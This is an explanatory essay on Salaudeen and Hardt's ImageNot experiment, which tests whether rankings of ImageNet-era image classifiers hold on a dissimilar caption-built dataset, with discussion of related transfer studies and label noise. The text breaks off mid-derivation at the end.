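# ImageNot: Salaudeen and Hardt on whether benchmark rankings carry over to other data

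## External validity and the difference between scores and rankings

In *ImageNot*, Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt (2024) built an image dataset to match ImageNet in size but differ from it in almost every other way. They then took nine neural network designs that researchers had developed around ImageNet and trained each from scratch on the new dataset. The designs ranked in the same order of accuracy as on ImageNet, though each got far fewer images right.

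Machine learning researchers mostly judge a new method by how well it does on a benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break a benchmark into four parts: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and test portions, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, an old and simple benchmark, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image, and the metric is accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so MNIST no longer separates good methods from better ones. The benchmark format dates from the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, needed a way to tell whether the research it funded was making progress on problems like translation and object recognition.

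A test score estimates the accuracy a model would reach on an unlimited supply of images of the same kind. The estimate is sound if the test images had no influence on the model, come independently from one source and are numerous enough. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee that the score will hold for images from another source.

ImageNet here means the dataset of the 2012 ImageNet challenge: photographs in 1,000 classes, about a thousand to a class. Its makers collected candidates from image search, largely from the photo site Flickr, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check that each picture showed what it was supposed to show. In 2012 a network called AlexNet beat its competitors on the challenge by about 11 percentage points, and most of the field turned to deep learning. The best error rate went from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. (The challenge allowed a model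 five guesses per image. The accuracies below allow one.)

That success also caused unease. For years researchers had chosen architectures (network designs, as distinct from learned weights) by how well they did on ImageNet. Training techniques such as dropout and batch normalization also became standard because they raised ImageNet accuracy. But ImageNet is an unusual dataset. It has 147 classes of dog, and it gives each image a single label even though, by one estimate that Freiesleben and Zezulka cite, about a fifth of the images could reasonably have several. Perhaps researchers had tuned their models to the particular test images, which everyone reused. Or perhaps they had arrived at architectures that suit ImageNet's kind of image and little else. Researchers could detect the first problem with a new test set of similar images, but they would need quite different data to detect the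 second.

Researchers use the terms internal and external validity differently. For Salaudeen and Hardt, a result has internal validity if it replicates under similar conditions and external validity if it replicates under very different ones. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 papers on evaluation failures, uses internal validity for flaws within a single benchmark, such as weak baselines or overuse of the test set, and external validity for any transfer from one benchmark to another problem. It therefore discusses altered ImageNet test sets under external validity, while Salaudeen and Hardt treat stable rankings on a new ImageNet test set as a form of internal validity. Their definition sets a stricter standard for external validity, which suits a study meant as a stress test.

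Liao and colleagues also distinguish between one method's advantage carrying over to a second problem and methods in general improving on the second problem as they improve on the first. ResNet, a 2015 architecture, is an example of the narrower case because it beats the older VGG on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a small dataset with ten classes. The broader claim is the one in doubt for ImageNet, and it does not always hold. Liao and colleagues cite work in which higher ImageNet accuracy did not tend to bring better results on chest X-rays.

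### Scores, order and gaps

Suppose three models label 80%, 60% and 40% of the images correctly on one benchmark, and 60%, 45% and 30% on another. The best model's accuracy is 20 percentage points lower on the second benchmark, but the models rank in the same order, so someone who used the first benchmark only to pick the best model would still have picked correctly.

Two benchmarks can rank models in the same order but differ in the size of the gaps between them. In this example, the best model is twice as accurate as the weakest on both benchmarks. If the second set of scores had been 60%, 59% and 30%, the order would be the same, but the best model would have lost nearly all of its lead over the runner-up, which may have taken years of work. The comparison also depends on how the gaps are measured. With scores of 60%, 40% and 20%, each model leads the next by as many points as on the first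 benchmark, but the best is now three times as accurate as the weakest. Salaudeen and Hardt use ratios, defining a model's relative improvement as its accuracy divided by AlexNet's on the same dataset.

A ranking can therefore carry over even when neither the scores nor the gaps between them do. Preserving the ranking is a weak requirement, except among nearly tied models, which can swap places by chance alone.

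### ImageNet models on new images

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to make ImageNet's test set a second time. They went back to Flickr for photographs from about the same years, gave Mechanical Turk workers close to the original task (a grid of 48 candidates, from which to pick those that show the class), and kept ten images for each of the 1,000 classes. They then ran more than sixty existing models on the result without retraining them. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points. The order hardly moved, as this selection from their results shows:

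| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Rank, original to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 to 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 to 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 to 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0 | 66.1 | 23 to 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 to 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 to 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 to 64 |

The shuffle at the top means little. With 10,000 test images the margin of error is about one point either way, and the two leaders were 0.4 points apart to begin with. Across all the models, a straight line predicts the new accuracy well:

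new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

A lead of ten points on the old test set thus became a lead of about eleven on the new one.

Why did the scores fall? Recht and colleagues write the difference in error between the old test set S and the new one S′ as a sum of three parts, where D and D′ are the populations of images behind the two sets and L is a model's error rate:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

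The last bracket is sampling error, which cannot exceed a point or two with this many images. The first is the effect of tuning models to the old test images. If that were the main cause, later models should have lost the most accuracy, since they followed more years of tuning, but they lost slightly less. This leaves the middle bracket, the effect of the new images being slightly different in kind. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their argument would miss a tuning effect that was equal for every model.

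They had direct evidence that small differences in the kind of image are enough to change scores. For each candidate image, they knew what share of the workers had selected it for its class. That share averaged 0.73 in the test set above. On a second version, with an average of 0.85, the models' accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than on the original test set, and on a third, with an average of 0.93, it was 2.1 points higher. All three versions drew on the same pool of Flickr photographs, and the researchers had removed wrongly labelled images by hand. Yet the choice of version moved the average score by about 14 points, as much as the gap between the worst and best of nearly all the convolutional networks after AlexNet. This makes it hard to treat an accuracy of, say, 78% as a property of the model alone.

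To show how the order could survive such swings, Recht and colleagues give a toy model. Each image has a difficulty, and difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Each network j has a single skill, s_j, and labels an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s_j − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. Averaging over the images gives

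accuracy of j = Φ( (s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

A new test set changes μ and σ in the same way for every network, so the network with the higher skill still has the higher accuracy. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and warn against taking it as the true explanation. The argument depends on treating skill as a single number. If one network were better at dogs and another at kitchen tools, a test set with fewer dogs could reverse their order. People feared this kind of reversal for architectures developed on ImageNet.

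Two other studies changed the pictures more. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to remove the help that models get from typical settings and poses. They paid people to photograph household objects at home, and randomly assigned the room (one of four), the camera's viewpoint (one of three) and the object's rotation (one of fifty). After checks they kept 50,000 of 95,824 images, in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. On those shared classes, six ImageNet-trained networks, from AlexNet to the best of 2018, scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Their accuracy still tracked their ImageNet accuracy, but this was an easy test of order because the networks were picked as top performers of their years and most of their scores were far apart.

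Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, kept ImageNet's classes but used no human judges. They searched LAION-400M, a set of 400 million web images with accompanying text, for images whose text contained a name of the class and closely matched its dictionary definition. The resulting dataset, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of the 1,000 classes. ImageNet-trained models lost 5 to 12 points on it, and a further 5 to 10 when Shirali and Hardt weighted each class by how often it occurred. LAIONet's images did not seem inherently harder, since the performance of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, differed by only 2% between the two datasets. But in almost two thirds of the classes, LAIONet's images were less alike than ImageNet's.

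Shirali and Hardt trace this to how people chose the pictures. An annotator who sees a photograph can prefer the typical lion or teapot, which narrows the class over many choices. A caption carries much less information than the image, so selecting by caption can skew the images' appearance less. This fits Recht and colleagues' finding that the pictures most workers agreed on were the easy ones. Shirali and Hardt tested this connection and found that the versions of the new ImageNet test set with less agreement among workers were closer to LAIONet. Their paper is about the drop in accuracy and its cause, but Freiesleben and Zezulka count LAIONet among the datasets on which model rankings stayed stable.

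The gaps between models' scores have held up less well than the models' order. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) kept the ImageNet images and collected better labels for them, allowing several per image. Accuracy under the old labels and accuracy under the new ones had a strong positive linear relationship among the less accurate half of their models, but a weaker one among the more accurate half. Some of the later progress on ImageNet may therefore have come from models getting better at reproducing its labels, including the doubtful ones.

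### Architectures on other datasets

All of these studies used models already trained on ImageNet, so it is hard to tell what carried over. The architecture might be better in general, or the trained network might just have learned more from ImageNet, which would help on any test with the same classes. Separating these explanations requires training the architectures again on other data.

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) did so as one part of a larger comparison in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They tested 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8%, on 12 other image datasets, covering subjects such as food, birds, cars, aircraft and textures. They used each network in three ways. First, they froze the ImageNet-trained network and fitted only a simple classifier on top of its output. Second, they fine-tuned it by continuing to train the whole network on the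 new data. Third, they discarded the ImageNet weights and trained the network from random initial weights.

ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the other datasets had a correlation of 0.99 for the frozen networks, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and 0.96 for the fine-tuned ones. For networks trained from scratch, the correlation dropped to 0.55. It was 0.29 on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, which is too weak to distinguish from chance, and 0.86 on the five larger ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite the study for near-perfect preservation of rank, which is fair for the networks that kept their ImageNet weights but overstates the result for those trained from scratch.

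There are reasons to be cautious about the low figure. The 16 networks lay within about nine points of each other on ImageNet, and noise hides a trend more easily when the range is narrow. Kornblith and colleagues themselves concluded that the field had broadly not overfit to ImageNet, and that architectures carried over even where weights did not. On a dataset of 196 car models, for instance, one of the strongest architectures reached 92.7% when trained from scratch and 93.3% when starting from ImageNet weights.

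They also found that differences in training can distort comparisons between architectures. When they first ran the frozen-network test with publicly available weights, the strong correlation was missing because the networks had been trained with different settings. A few common settings changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but changed accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as the gap between the best and worst networks. The correlation of 0.99 appeared only after they retrained every network in the same way.

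Each of these tests left some part of ImageNet in place, or gave up its scale:

| Test | Classes | Images | Labelling | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet test set | ImageNet's | Flickr, as before | As before | ImageNet |
| ObjectNet | 113 shared with ImageNet | New photographs taken at home | Photographer told which object to show | ImageNet |
| LAIONet | 915 of ImageNet's | Web images | Matching of captions | ImageNet |
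| Twelve datasets, from scratch | Other classes, some overlapping | Existing research datasets | Each dataset's own | The dataset itself |

The from-scratch runs changed the most about the ImageNet setup, but the largest of the twelve datasets had only 75,750 training images, compared with about a million in ImageNet. On the small datasets, the order of the architectures was unreliable. Nobody had changed the classes, image source, labelling and training data together while keeping ImageNet's size, so it was unknown whether the architectures would stay in the same order under those conditions.

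## How ImageNot was built and what its rankings showed

Salaudeen and Hardt identify five confounds in earlier studies, meaning factors other than the quality of the architectures that could have kept the rankings stable. They set out to change all five at once. Some studies reused ImageNet's own images, so any tuning to those images carried over. Some took new images from the same source, and some kept the same classes. Some had people label the images as ImageNet's makers did, which favours pictures that are typical of their class. Most used models already trained on ImageNet, so a network that had learned more from ImageNet could keep its lead on any similar test.

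ImageNot's images come from LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion web images with captions, which removes the first two confounds. None of its 1,000 classes is an ImageNet class, but the dataset matches ImageNet's size, with about 1,000 images per class. Software picked the images for each class by their captions, with no human annotators. Each architecture started from random weights and learned only from ImageNot.

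ImageNot and ImageNet both consist of pictures from the web and take their classes from the same lexical database. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's department slightly overstates the difference by describing ImageNot as differing from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but scale and number of classes.

### From captions to classes

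That database is WordNet, which groups English words by meaning. Each meaning is a "synset", with a short definition (its gloss) and a list of synonyms (its lemmas). The word "car" shares one synset with "automobile", for a motor vehicle with four wheels, and another with "railcar", for a vehicle that runs on rails. WordNet also arranges synsets in a tree from general to specific. A husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog, and so on up to mammals and broader categories.

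Salaudeen and Hardt adapted the method behind LAIONet, the earlier recreation of ImageNet from captions, and chose their classes in eight steps:

1. Find every noun synset that occurs in LAION-5B's captions.
2. Remove any synset that matches an ImageNet class or one of its synonyms.
3. Drop synsets with too few captioned images.
4. Take the smallest part of the WordNet tree that contains all the remaining synsets, and keep only those at the tips of its branches. With both "cheese" and "brie" on the list, for example, only "brie" would stay, so no class contains another.
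5. Remove synsets that an automatic text classifier flags as "not safe for work".
6. Discard captions that name several classes, since the image could then belong to more than one.
7. Compare captions with the definitions of their synsets, and drop any synset whose best-matching captions have an average similarity below 0.82.
8. Rank the remaining synsets by average similarity and keep the top 1,000.

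The last two steps rely on RoBERTa, a language model that can turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. If e(c) is the embedding of a caption and e(g) that of a definition, their similarity is

similarity(c, g) = e(c) · e(g) / (‖e(c)‖ ‖e(g)‖),

which equals 1 when the two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. A caption about a railcar should score higher against the rail definition of "car" than against the road one, so the comparison also helps to separate different meanings of a word. The threshold of 0.82 has no deeper significance. Salaudeen and Hardt found it to be the strictest cut-off that still left enough classes with enough images. In the finished dataset the average similarity is 0.91.

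Salaudeen and Hardt chose RoBERTa because it works on text alone and was never trained on ImageNet, so its choices could not be biased towards pictures that look like ImageNet's. An indirect link remains, because the creators of LAION-5B kept only images that matched their captions according to the image-text model CLIP, whose training involved some knowledge of ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt answer that LAION-5B is so large that its images are not already too similar to ImageNet's. That is plausible, although size alone does not remove the effect of filtering every image with CLIP.

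Salaudeen and Hardt call their classes arbitrary. The subject matter is arbitrary, but the final ranking favours meanings that web captions describe in roughly the terms a dictionary would.

Salaudeen and Hardt published the class names and their code, but not the images or links to them, so anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has to rebuild the dataset. David Thiel, a Stanford researcher, had found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B in 2023, and although Salaudeen and Hardt filtered out suspect classes, they had not looked at every picture.

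### How the two datasets differ

| | ImageNet | ImageNot |
|---|---|---|
| Image source | Image search, largely Flickr | LAION-5B |
| Who or what matched images to classes | Human annotators | Text similarity |
| Test images per class | 50 | 100 |
| Synsets in the WordNet tree that spans the classes | 1,860 | 1,877 |
| Median depth of a class in WordNet | 10 | 8 |
| Accuracy of the best architecture | About 85% | About 60% |

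ImageNet and ImageNot share no classes, but they share 23% of the parent synsets, the more general categories directly above the classes. Their category trees are also similar in shape, with nearly the same number of synsets and links. They differ in how the classes cluster. ImageNet has 147 kinds of dog, so a model must learn fine distinctions between breeds, whereas Salaudeen and Hardt did not try to include such groups in ImageNot.

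ImageNot's classes also sit higher in the tree than ImageNet's, so they are broader, and the images within each class vary more. Salaudeen and Hardt compared the CLIP embeddings of images from the same class and found that ImageNet's were more alike. (One sentence in their paper mistakenly reverses this comparison.) Shirali and Hardt had found the same contrast between ImageNet and LAIONet, which suggests that choosing images by caption explains part of the difference.

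ImageNot's labels are also much less reliable than ImageNet's. When ImageNet's makers checked 80 synsets from different depths of the tree, an average of 99.7% of the images were labeled correctly. Salaudeen and Hardt deliberately did not clean ImageNot's labels. They point to the low accuracies on ImageNot as a sign of label noise, but more varied images would also lower accuracy, so we can't tell from the scores how many labels are wrong.

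As an overall check, they trained a classifier to tell whether an image came from ImageNet or ImageNot, and it was right 97% of the time. The difference in subjects must make this easier, since if the labels are right, a picture of a beagle can only be from ImageNet. Still, a classifier could hardly do so well if the caption search had produced a second ImageNet.

### Training the architectures

Salaudeen and Hardt wanted to know whether researchers would have recognised the same advances on ImageNot as on the other dataset. They therefore chose architectures that had marked a change in design and that were widely available in public software libraries, which they took as a sign of influence. The April 2024 version of the study covered six:

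- AlexNet (2012), which showed how well deep convolutional networks could work. Such networks pass small learned filters over an image.
- VGG (2014), which was deeper and used smaller filters.
- ResNet (2016), with connections that skip over layers and make very deep networks easier to train.
- DenseNet (2017), which connects each layer to all the others.
- EfficientNet (2019), which scales a network's depth, width and image resolution together.
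- ConvNeXt (2022), which combined components of earlier convolutional networks to compete with vision transformers, a newer type of network.

Salaudeen and Hardt left out vision transformers because they wanted only architectures developed to improve ImageNet accuracy. Their reference order on ImageNet, from weakest to strongest, was AlexNet, ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-161, ResNet-152, ConvNeXt Large and EfficientNet V2 Large. The December 2025 revision has nine architectures, again with AlexNet at the bottom and EfficientNet V2 at the top.

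For the ImageNet accuracies, Salaudeen and Hardt used ready-trained models from Torch Hub, a public library. For ImageNot they had to train the models themselves, and they found that architectures developed for ImageNet did not readily train well on the new data without some adjustment. Because they knew what order to expect, these adjustments could have biased the ranking. If ResNet had come out below VGG, they might have kept adjusting ResNet's training until it moved up, and then stopped. Done often enough, even without any intent to cheat, this would reproduce the ImageNet order on almost any dataset.

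To prevent this, they fixed limits in advance. In the 2024 version, they could adjust only the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the schedule by which it changes, and the weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). Every architecture had the same candidate values, the same number of training runs, and the same maximum run length. They could add new values only if a model failed to train.

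Salaudeen and Hardt trained each architecture on ImageNot only four times, varying just the learning rate (0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001). They also did without many modern aids, such as data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images. They acknowledge that some architectures probably fell short of their best accuracy as a result.

The limits still left room for judgement. Salaudeen and Hardt added candidate values by hand after looking at how training had gone, and whoever decides that a model has "failed to train" knows the expected order. The values were not neutral either. The Torch Hub version of EfficientNet V2 used a learning rate of 0.5 and a weight decay of 0.00002, which were both available on ImageNot, while ConvNeXt's learning rate of 0.001 was not. This may have helped EfficientNet V2 stay ahead of ConvNeXt, though it would not explain the order of the older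 networks.

In another respect, the limits made the test harder to pass. The Torch Hub versions of EfficientNet V2 and ConvNeXt were trained with data augmentation and other techniques that the older networks' recipes lacked. Kornblith and colleagues had shown that such differences in training can distort comparisons between architectures. The newest networks kept their lead in the 2024 runs on ImageNot, where every architecture had much the same plain recipe. If they had led on ImageNet only because of better training recipes, they should have lost that lead on ImageNot.

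### The order and the gaps

The architectures ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets. Their accuracies ranged from about 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot. Random guessing would give 0.1% on either dataset.

Which images happened to be in the test set probably had little effect on the ranking. With 100 test images in each of 1,000 classes, the margin of error on an accuracy near 50% is about 0.3 percentage points. The same architecture can also reach a somewhat different accuracy each time it is trained from new random weights, and a larger test set does not reduce that variation.

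The gaps between architectures also carried over when measured as ratios. Salaudeen and Hardt plotted the relative improvements over AlexNet on ImageNot against those on ImageNet. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.01, and the correlation was 0.99. Based on rounded accuracies, the best architecture was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both ImageNet (85/57) and ImageNot (60/40), but its lead in percentage points fell from about 28 to about 20.

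The slope is more informative than the correlation. The correlation of 0.99 would be the same for the raw accuracies, because dividing every accuracy on a dataset by the same number does not change it. It means that the points lie close to a straight line, which they could do even if the leads on ImageNot were half as large. A slope near 1 means that the relative improvements were about equal on the two datasets.

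Label noise alone could produce such a pattern. Suppose that ImageNot were just like ImageNet except that a share ρ of its test labels were random. A model with accuracy a would then score about

(1 − ρ) × a,

because a random label would match the model's answer only about once in a thousand times. Every accuracy would shrink by the same factor, and the ratios between them would stay as they were. The actual drops, from 57% to 40% and from 85% to 60%, both correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.3. This is only an illustration, since ImageNot's training labels are noisy as well and its images differ in many other ways. But it shows how accuracies can fall a long way without any change in how the architectures compare.

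### Less tidy findings

Salaudeen and Hardt also trained the architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10, whose 60,000 images measure only 32 by 32 pixels. The order held only within the margin of error. In the 2024 version, ConvNeXt scored slightly higher than EfficientNet V2 on average over three runs, but their error bars overlapped. Close results are unsurprising on such an easy dataset. A lead of ten points on ImageNet corresponded to a lead of less than two on CIFAR-10, so the range from AlexNet to the best network shrank to about five points.

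Salaudeen and Hardt also tested the models on altered images without retraining them. They used 17 versions of each test set, the original and 16 with changes such as blurring, rotation, cropping or inverted colours, and averaged each model's accuracy over all of them. Accuracy fell, and in the revised study the architectures at the top swapped places. This happened on both ImageNet and ImageNot, so it is weak evidence that the two datasets disagree, but it does suggest that the order at the top depends on whether the test images are clean. In the 2024 version, the order under individual distortions was less stable on ImageNot than on ImageNet, which Salaudeen and Hardt attributed to their limited tuning.

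The datasets differed most clearly in their value for pretraining, where a network first learns from one dataset and then adapts to another. Salaudeen and Hardt took networks trained on ImageNet or ImageNot and adapted them to CIFAR-10, either by fine-tuning all the layers or by retraining only the last one. Architectures that did better on ImageNot generally did better after adaptation too, but ImageNet was clearly the better dataset to start from. Salaudeen and Hardt suspect that noise in ImageNot, which was built from captions, partly explains the gap.

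### The 2024 and 2025 versions

The study began during Salaudeen's internship with Hardt in autumn 2023. The April 2024 version and the later revision tested different numbers of architectures. The best accuracy on ImageNot was about 50% in the April version, ten points lower than in the revision. The April version also had narrower rules on tuning, which probably explains part of the difference.

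The architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet in both the 2024 and the revised results, but the gaps between them changed. In 2024 the line relating ImageNot accuracy to ImageNet accuracy had a slope of 0.46, so a ten-point lead on ImageNet corresponded to 4.6 points on ImageNot. The revised accuracies imply about seven points. Given a best accuracy of 50% on ImageNot, the earlier slope puts AlexNet at roughly 37%. The best architecture would then be about 1.35 times as accurate as AlexNet, compared with 1.5 times on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt already described the relative improvements as roughly the same in 2024, but they matched closely only after the revision. The correlation was 0.99 in 2024, about as high as in the revised results.

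If tuning was the reason, it seems to have mattered more for the strongest networks than for AlexNet. The match in gap size across ImageNot and the other dataset would then depend on the experimenters' tuning, so it would be less secure than the match in order.

The claims about pretraining changed as well. In the 2024 abstract, Salaudeen and Hardt described ImageNot as about as useful as ImageNet for pretraining and said that the identical ranking also held for fine-tuned models. In the abstract of the revision, dated 4 December 2025, they claim identical rankings for models trained from scratch. Salaudeen lists the paper as a 2026 publication in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

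## The argument that benchmarks should be judged by their rankings

Hardt draws a general lesson from the experiment. In an article from 2025, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he calls model rankings the "primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". The publisher's summary of Hardt's 2026 book of the same title gives the same thesis, with "product" in place of "export". Written out in steps, the argument is:

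1. Nine architectures ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet.
2. ImageNot differs from ImageNet in the ways that could have mattered: its classes, its images and how they got their labels.
3. The nine architectures stand for the progress that researchers made on ImageNet.
4. So that progress was not peculiar to ImageNet.
5. A benchmark's main job is to rank methods.
6. So a benchmark can do its job even if its scores do not carry over to other data.

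The experiment bears on the claim about progress. It cannot settle what benchmarks are for, which needs an argument of its own.

### Close pairs and repeated runs

An exact match in the order of nine models is less surprising than it would be if all 362,880 possible orders were equally likely. Models as far apart in accuracy as AlexNet and EfficientNet V2 would probably keep their order on almost any large set of photographs, so most of the information comes from whether models with similar accuracy keep theirs.

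Salaudeen and Hardt name two such pairs: EfficientNet V2 with ConvNeXt, and ResNet-152 with DenseNet-161. Inception V3, a network that applies filters of several sizes in parallel, ranks between the models in the second pair. If luck alone decided the order within the top two and within the middle three, and the rest of the ranking were fixed, the exact ImageNet order would still come up once in twelve tries. That assumption is too pessimistic, but one in twelve gives a better idea of the strength of the evidence than one in 362,880.

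Luck matters more when a network's accuracy varies more from one training run to the next. Salaudeen and Hardt repeated their training runs on CIFAR-10 but report no repeats on ImageNot, where training took about 800 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for CIFAR-10.

Some gaps are therefore much better established than others. In Recht and colleagues' measurements, ResNet-152 led Inception V3 by 0.3 points on ImageNet. Since ten points on ImageNet correspond to about seven on ImageNot, the expected lead on ImageNot is only 0.2 points, and a second run could easily reverse it. DenseNet-161 led VGG-19 by 2.9 points on ImageNet, so its expected lead on ImageNot is about two points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

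The relative improvements also matched, so the case does not rest on the order alone. This support is limited, because AlexNet is so far below the other networks that it strongly influences the fitted line. The experiment is good evidence that the large advances carried over, but weak evidence about advances of less than a point.

### What the two datasets have in common

ImageNot removes five confounds, but like ImageNet it uses web images and WordNet classes, and the two are indirectly linked through CLIP. They also have the same scale, a single label per image and roughly equal class sizes. Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that ImageNet's scale and diversity may be all that makes it special for benchmarking. They held scale fixed, so their experiment cannot show how much it matters. Kornblith and colleagues found a weak correlation for networks trained from scratch on small datasets, which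 suggests that scale matters a good deal.

Class sizes could also affect the ranking. In many practical collections, a few classes make up most of the images, and an architecture that learns well from a handful of examples might rank higher. Experiments on ImageNot could not test this because its classes are equal in size.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, used datasets less like ImageNet. They found that the twelve datasets Kornblith and colleagues had used all came from the web, often through the same search engines. They then chose six datasets that people had collected to solve a practical problem. On each, they fine-tuned 19 ImageNet-trained models, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and searched widely for the best training settings.

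Across the full range of models, higher ImageNet accuracy went with better results. Among models above 70% on ImageNet, the relationship was mostly weak. The last column gives the slope of the best-fitting line, meaning the points gained on the task for each additional point on ImageNet, with every task's metric rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

| Task | Training images | Classes | Points gained per ImageNet point |
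|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 14,071 | 15 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in human cells | 22,582 | 28 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 46,372 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 17,118 | 5 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 21,600 | 10 | 0.00 |

The correlations for these models ranged from 0.05 to 0.44, so ImageNet accuracy poorly predicted which of the better models would do best.

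Fang and colleagues used the results of public competitions to check whether a flat line could mean that a task is easy and every decent model is already close to the best achievable score. For diabetic eye disease, the winning team scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with clinicians, where 1 is perfect. Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 0.896 after they added larger images, more training data and more varied alterations of the training pictures. The deeper ResNet-152, which does better on ImageNet, reached 0.890 with similar changes. The winning score shows that there was still room to improve, but switching to the better ImageNet architecture did not raise the score.

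These results do not directly contradict ImageNot's. Fang and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which may have narrowed the differences between architectures. Their datasets were also at least twenty times smaller than ImageNot and had far fewer classes. The usual ranking might return if someone trained the same architectures from scratch on a million medical scans.

Fang and colleagues describe a study by Tuggener and colleagues whose method is closer to ImageNot's. It trained 500 convolutional architectures on another group of datasets, several of them not from the web. Accuracy on these datasets correlated poorly with ImageNet accuracy when the networks were trained from scratch, and more strongly when they were trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The claim that progress was not peculiar to ImageNet is therefore well supported for large collections of web photographs,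 but much less so for other kinds of images.

### The choice of architectures

All nine architectures had succeeded on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt picked the version of each that had done best there, which suits their question of whether researchers would have recognised the same advances on ImageNot. They also make the stronger suggestion that ImageNot could have led to the same improvements if it had been the benchmark at the time.

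The bigger claim requires that researchers working on ImageNot would have found these designs in the first place. During the ImageNet years, researchers tried many ideas and dropped those that did not raise accuracy. Some of the rejected designs might have beaten all nine on ImageNot, and an experiment limited to designs that were kept could not detect them. The comparison also includes no method from before AlexNet, so it leaves open whether AlexNet would have beaten older techniques as strikingly on ImageNot. To test the bigger claim, someone would have to train designs that failed on ImageNet, or repeat part of the search on ImageNot.

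The Vision Transformer, one of the nine, does offer some reassurance. Added in the revised study, it adapts a design from language processing instead of building on earlier ImageNet networks, yet it ranked in the same place on both datasets.

In the revised study, Salaudeen and Hardt also started from the training recipe that had produced each reference model on ImageNet, and changed it only if a network failed to train. The recipes for AlexNet and VGG-19 specified 90 passes through the data, while those for ConvNeXt and EfficientNet V2 specified 600 and included techniques such as blending pairs of training images. The study therefore compares combinations of architecture and recipe. This does little to weaken the claim that progress on ImageNet carried over, since better recipes were part of that progress, but it makes it harder to credit the architectures alone. The recipes may also help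 explain why the strongest networks gained more than AlexNet between the 2024 version and the revision.

### Noisy labels and the order of models

Salaudeen and Hardt also conclude that a benchmark may not need clean labels to measure progress. The simplest case is purely random noise, which shrinks every accuracy by about the same factor. More exactly, if a share ρ of the test labels is random among K classes, a model with accuracy a will score

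(1 − ρ)a + ρ/K,

where the last term comes from lucky matches and is negligible with 1,000 classes. The formula is the same for every model and rises with a, so the expected order stays the same whatever the noise, as long as some labels are not random.

Random noise preserves the ratios between scores only when there are many classes. With two classes and ρ = 0.3, accuracies of 85% and 57% would become 74.5% and 54.9%, and the ratio between them would drop from 1.49 to 1.36. Random noise also increases the number of test images needed to establish a ranking. It multiplies every lead by 1 − ρ, and the number of images needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, a rule that Hardt treats as basic to benchmarking. At ρ = 0.3, separating the same two models takes roughly twice as many images.

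Label errors that match one model's mistakes damage a ranking more than random errors do. Suppose model A labels 80% of the images correctly and model B 78%, but 6% of the test labels are wrong. If all of these errors fall on images where A is right and B is wrong, and each wrong label is the one B gives, A's score falls to 74% and B's rises to 84%. This reverses their order, which a much larger amount of random noise could not do on average.

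Something like this could happen on ImageNot, because the same matching of captions supplied both the training labels and the test labels. For example, if the software had mixed baseball players with cake mixture in the class "batter", the test would have marked a network correct for repeating the mistake. But all nine networks learned from the same labels, and if they picked up such mistakes equally, their ranking would not change. Salaudeen and Hardt did not measure how the label errors relate to each network's errors.

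According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the ImageNot result inspired a theoretical study of noisy labels. In *Don’t Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) consider two binary classifiers, one more accurate than the other. A benchmark maker has the budget for a fixed number of labels from people who are right more often than not. The usual practice is to collect several labels for each item and take a majority vote. Dorner and Hardt prove that, if the budget is large enough, labeling more items once each gives a better chance of identifying the more accurate classifier.

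To see why, count +1 when only the better classifier matches the label, −1 when only the worse one does, and 0 when the two agree. The better classifier wins if the total is positive. If each label is correct with probability q, the true lead is ε, and all errors are independent, the average count per item is

(2q − 1)ε.

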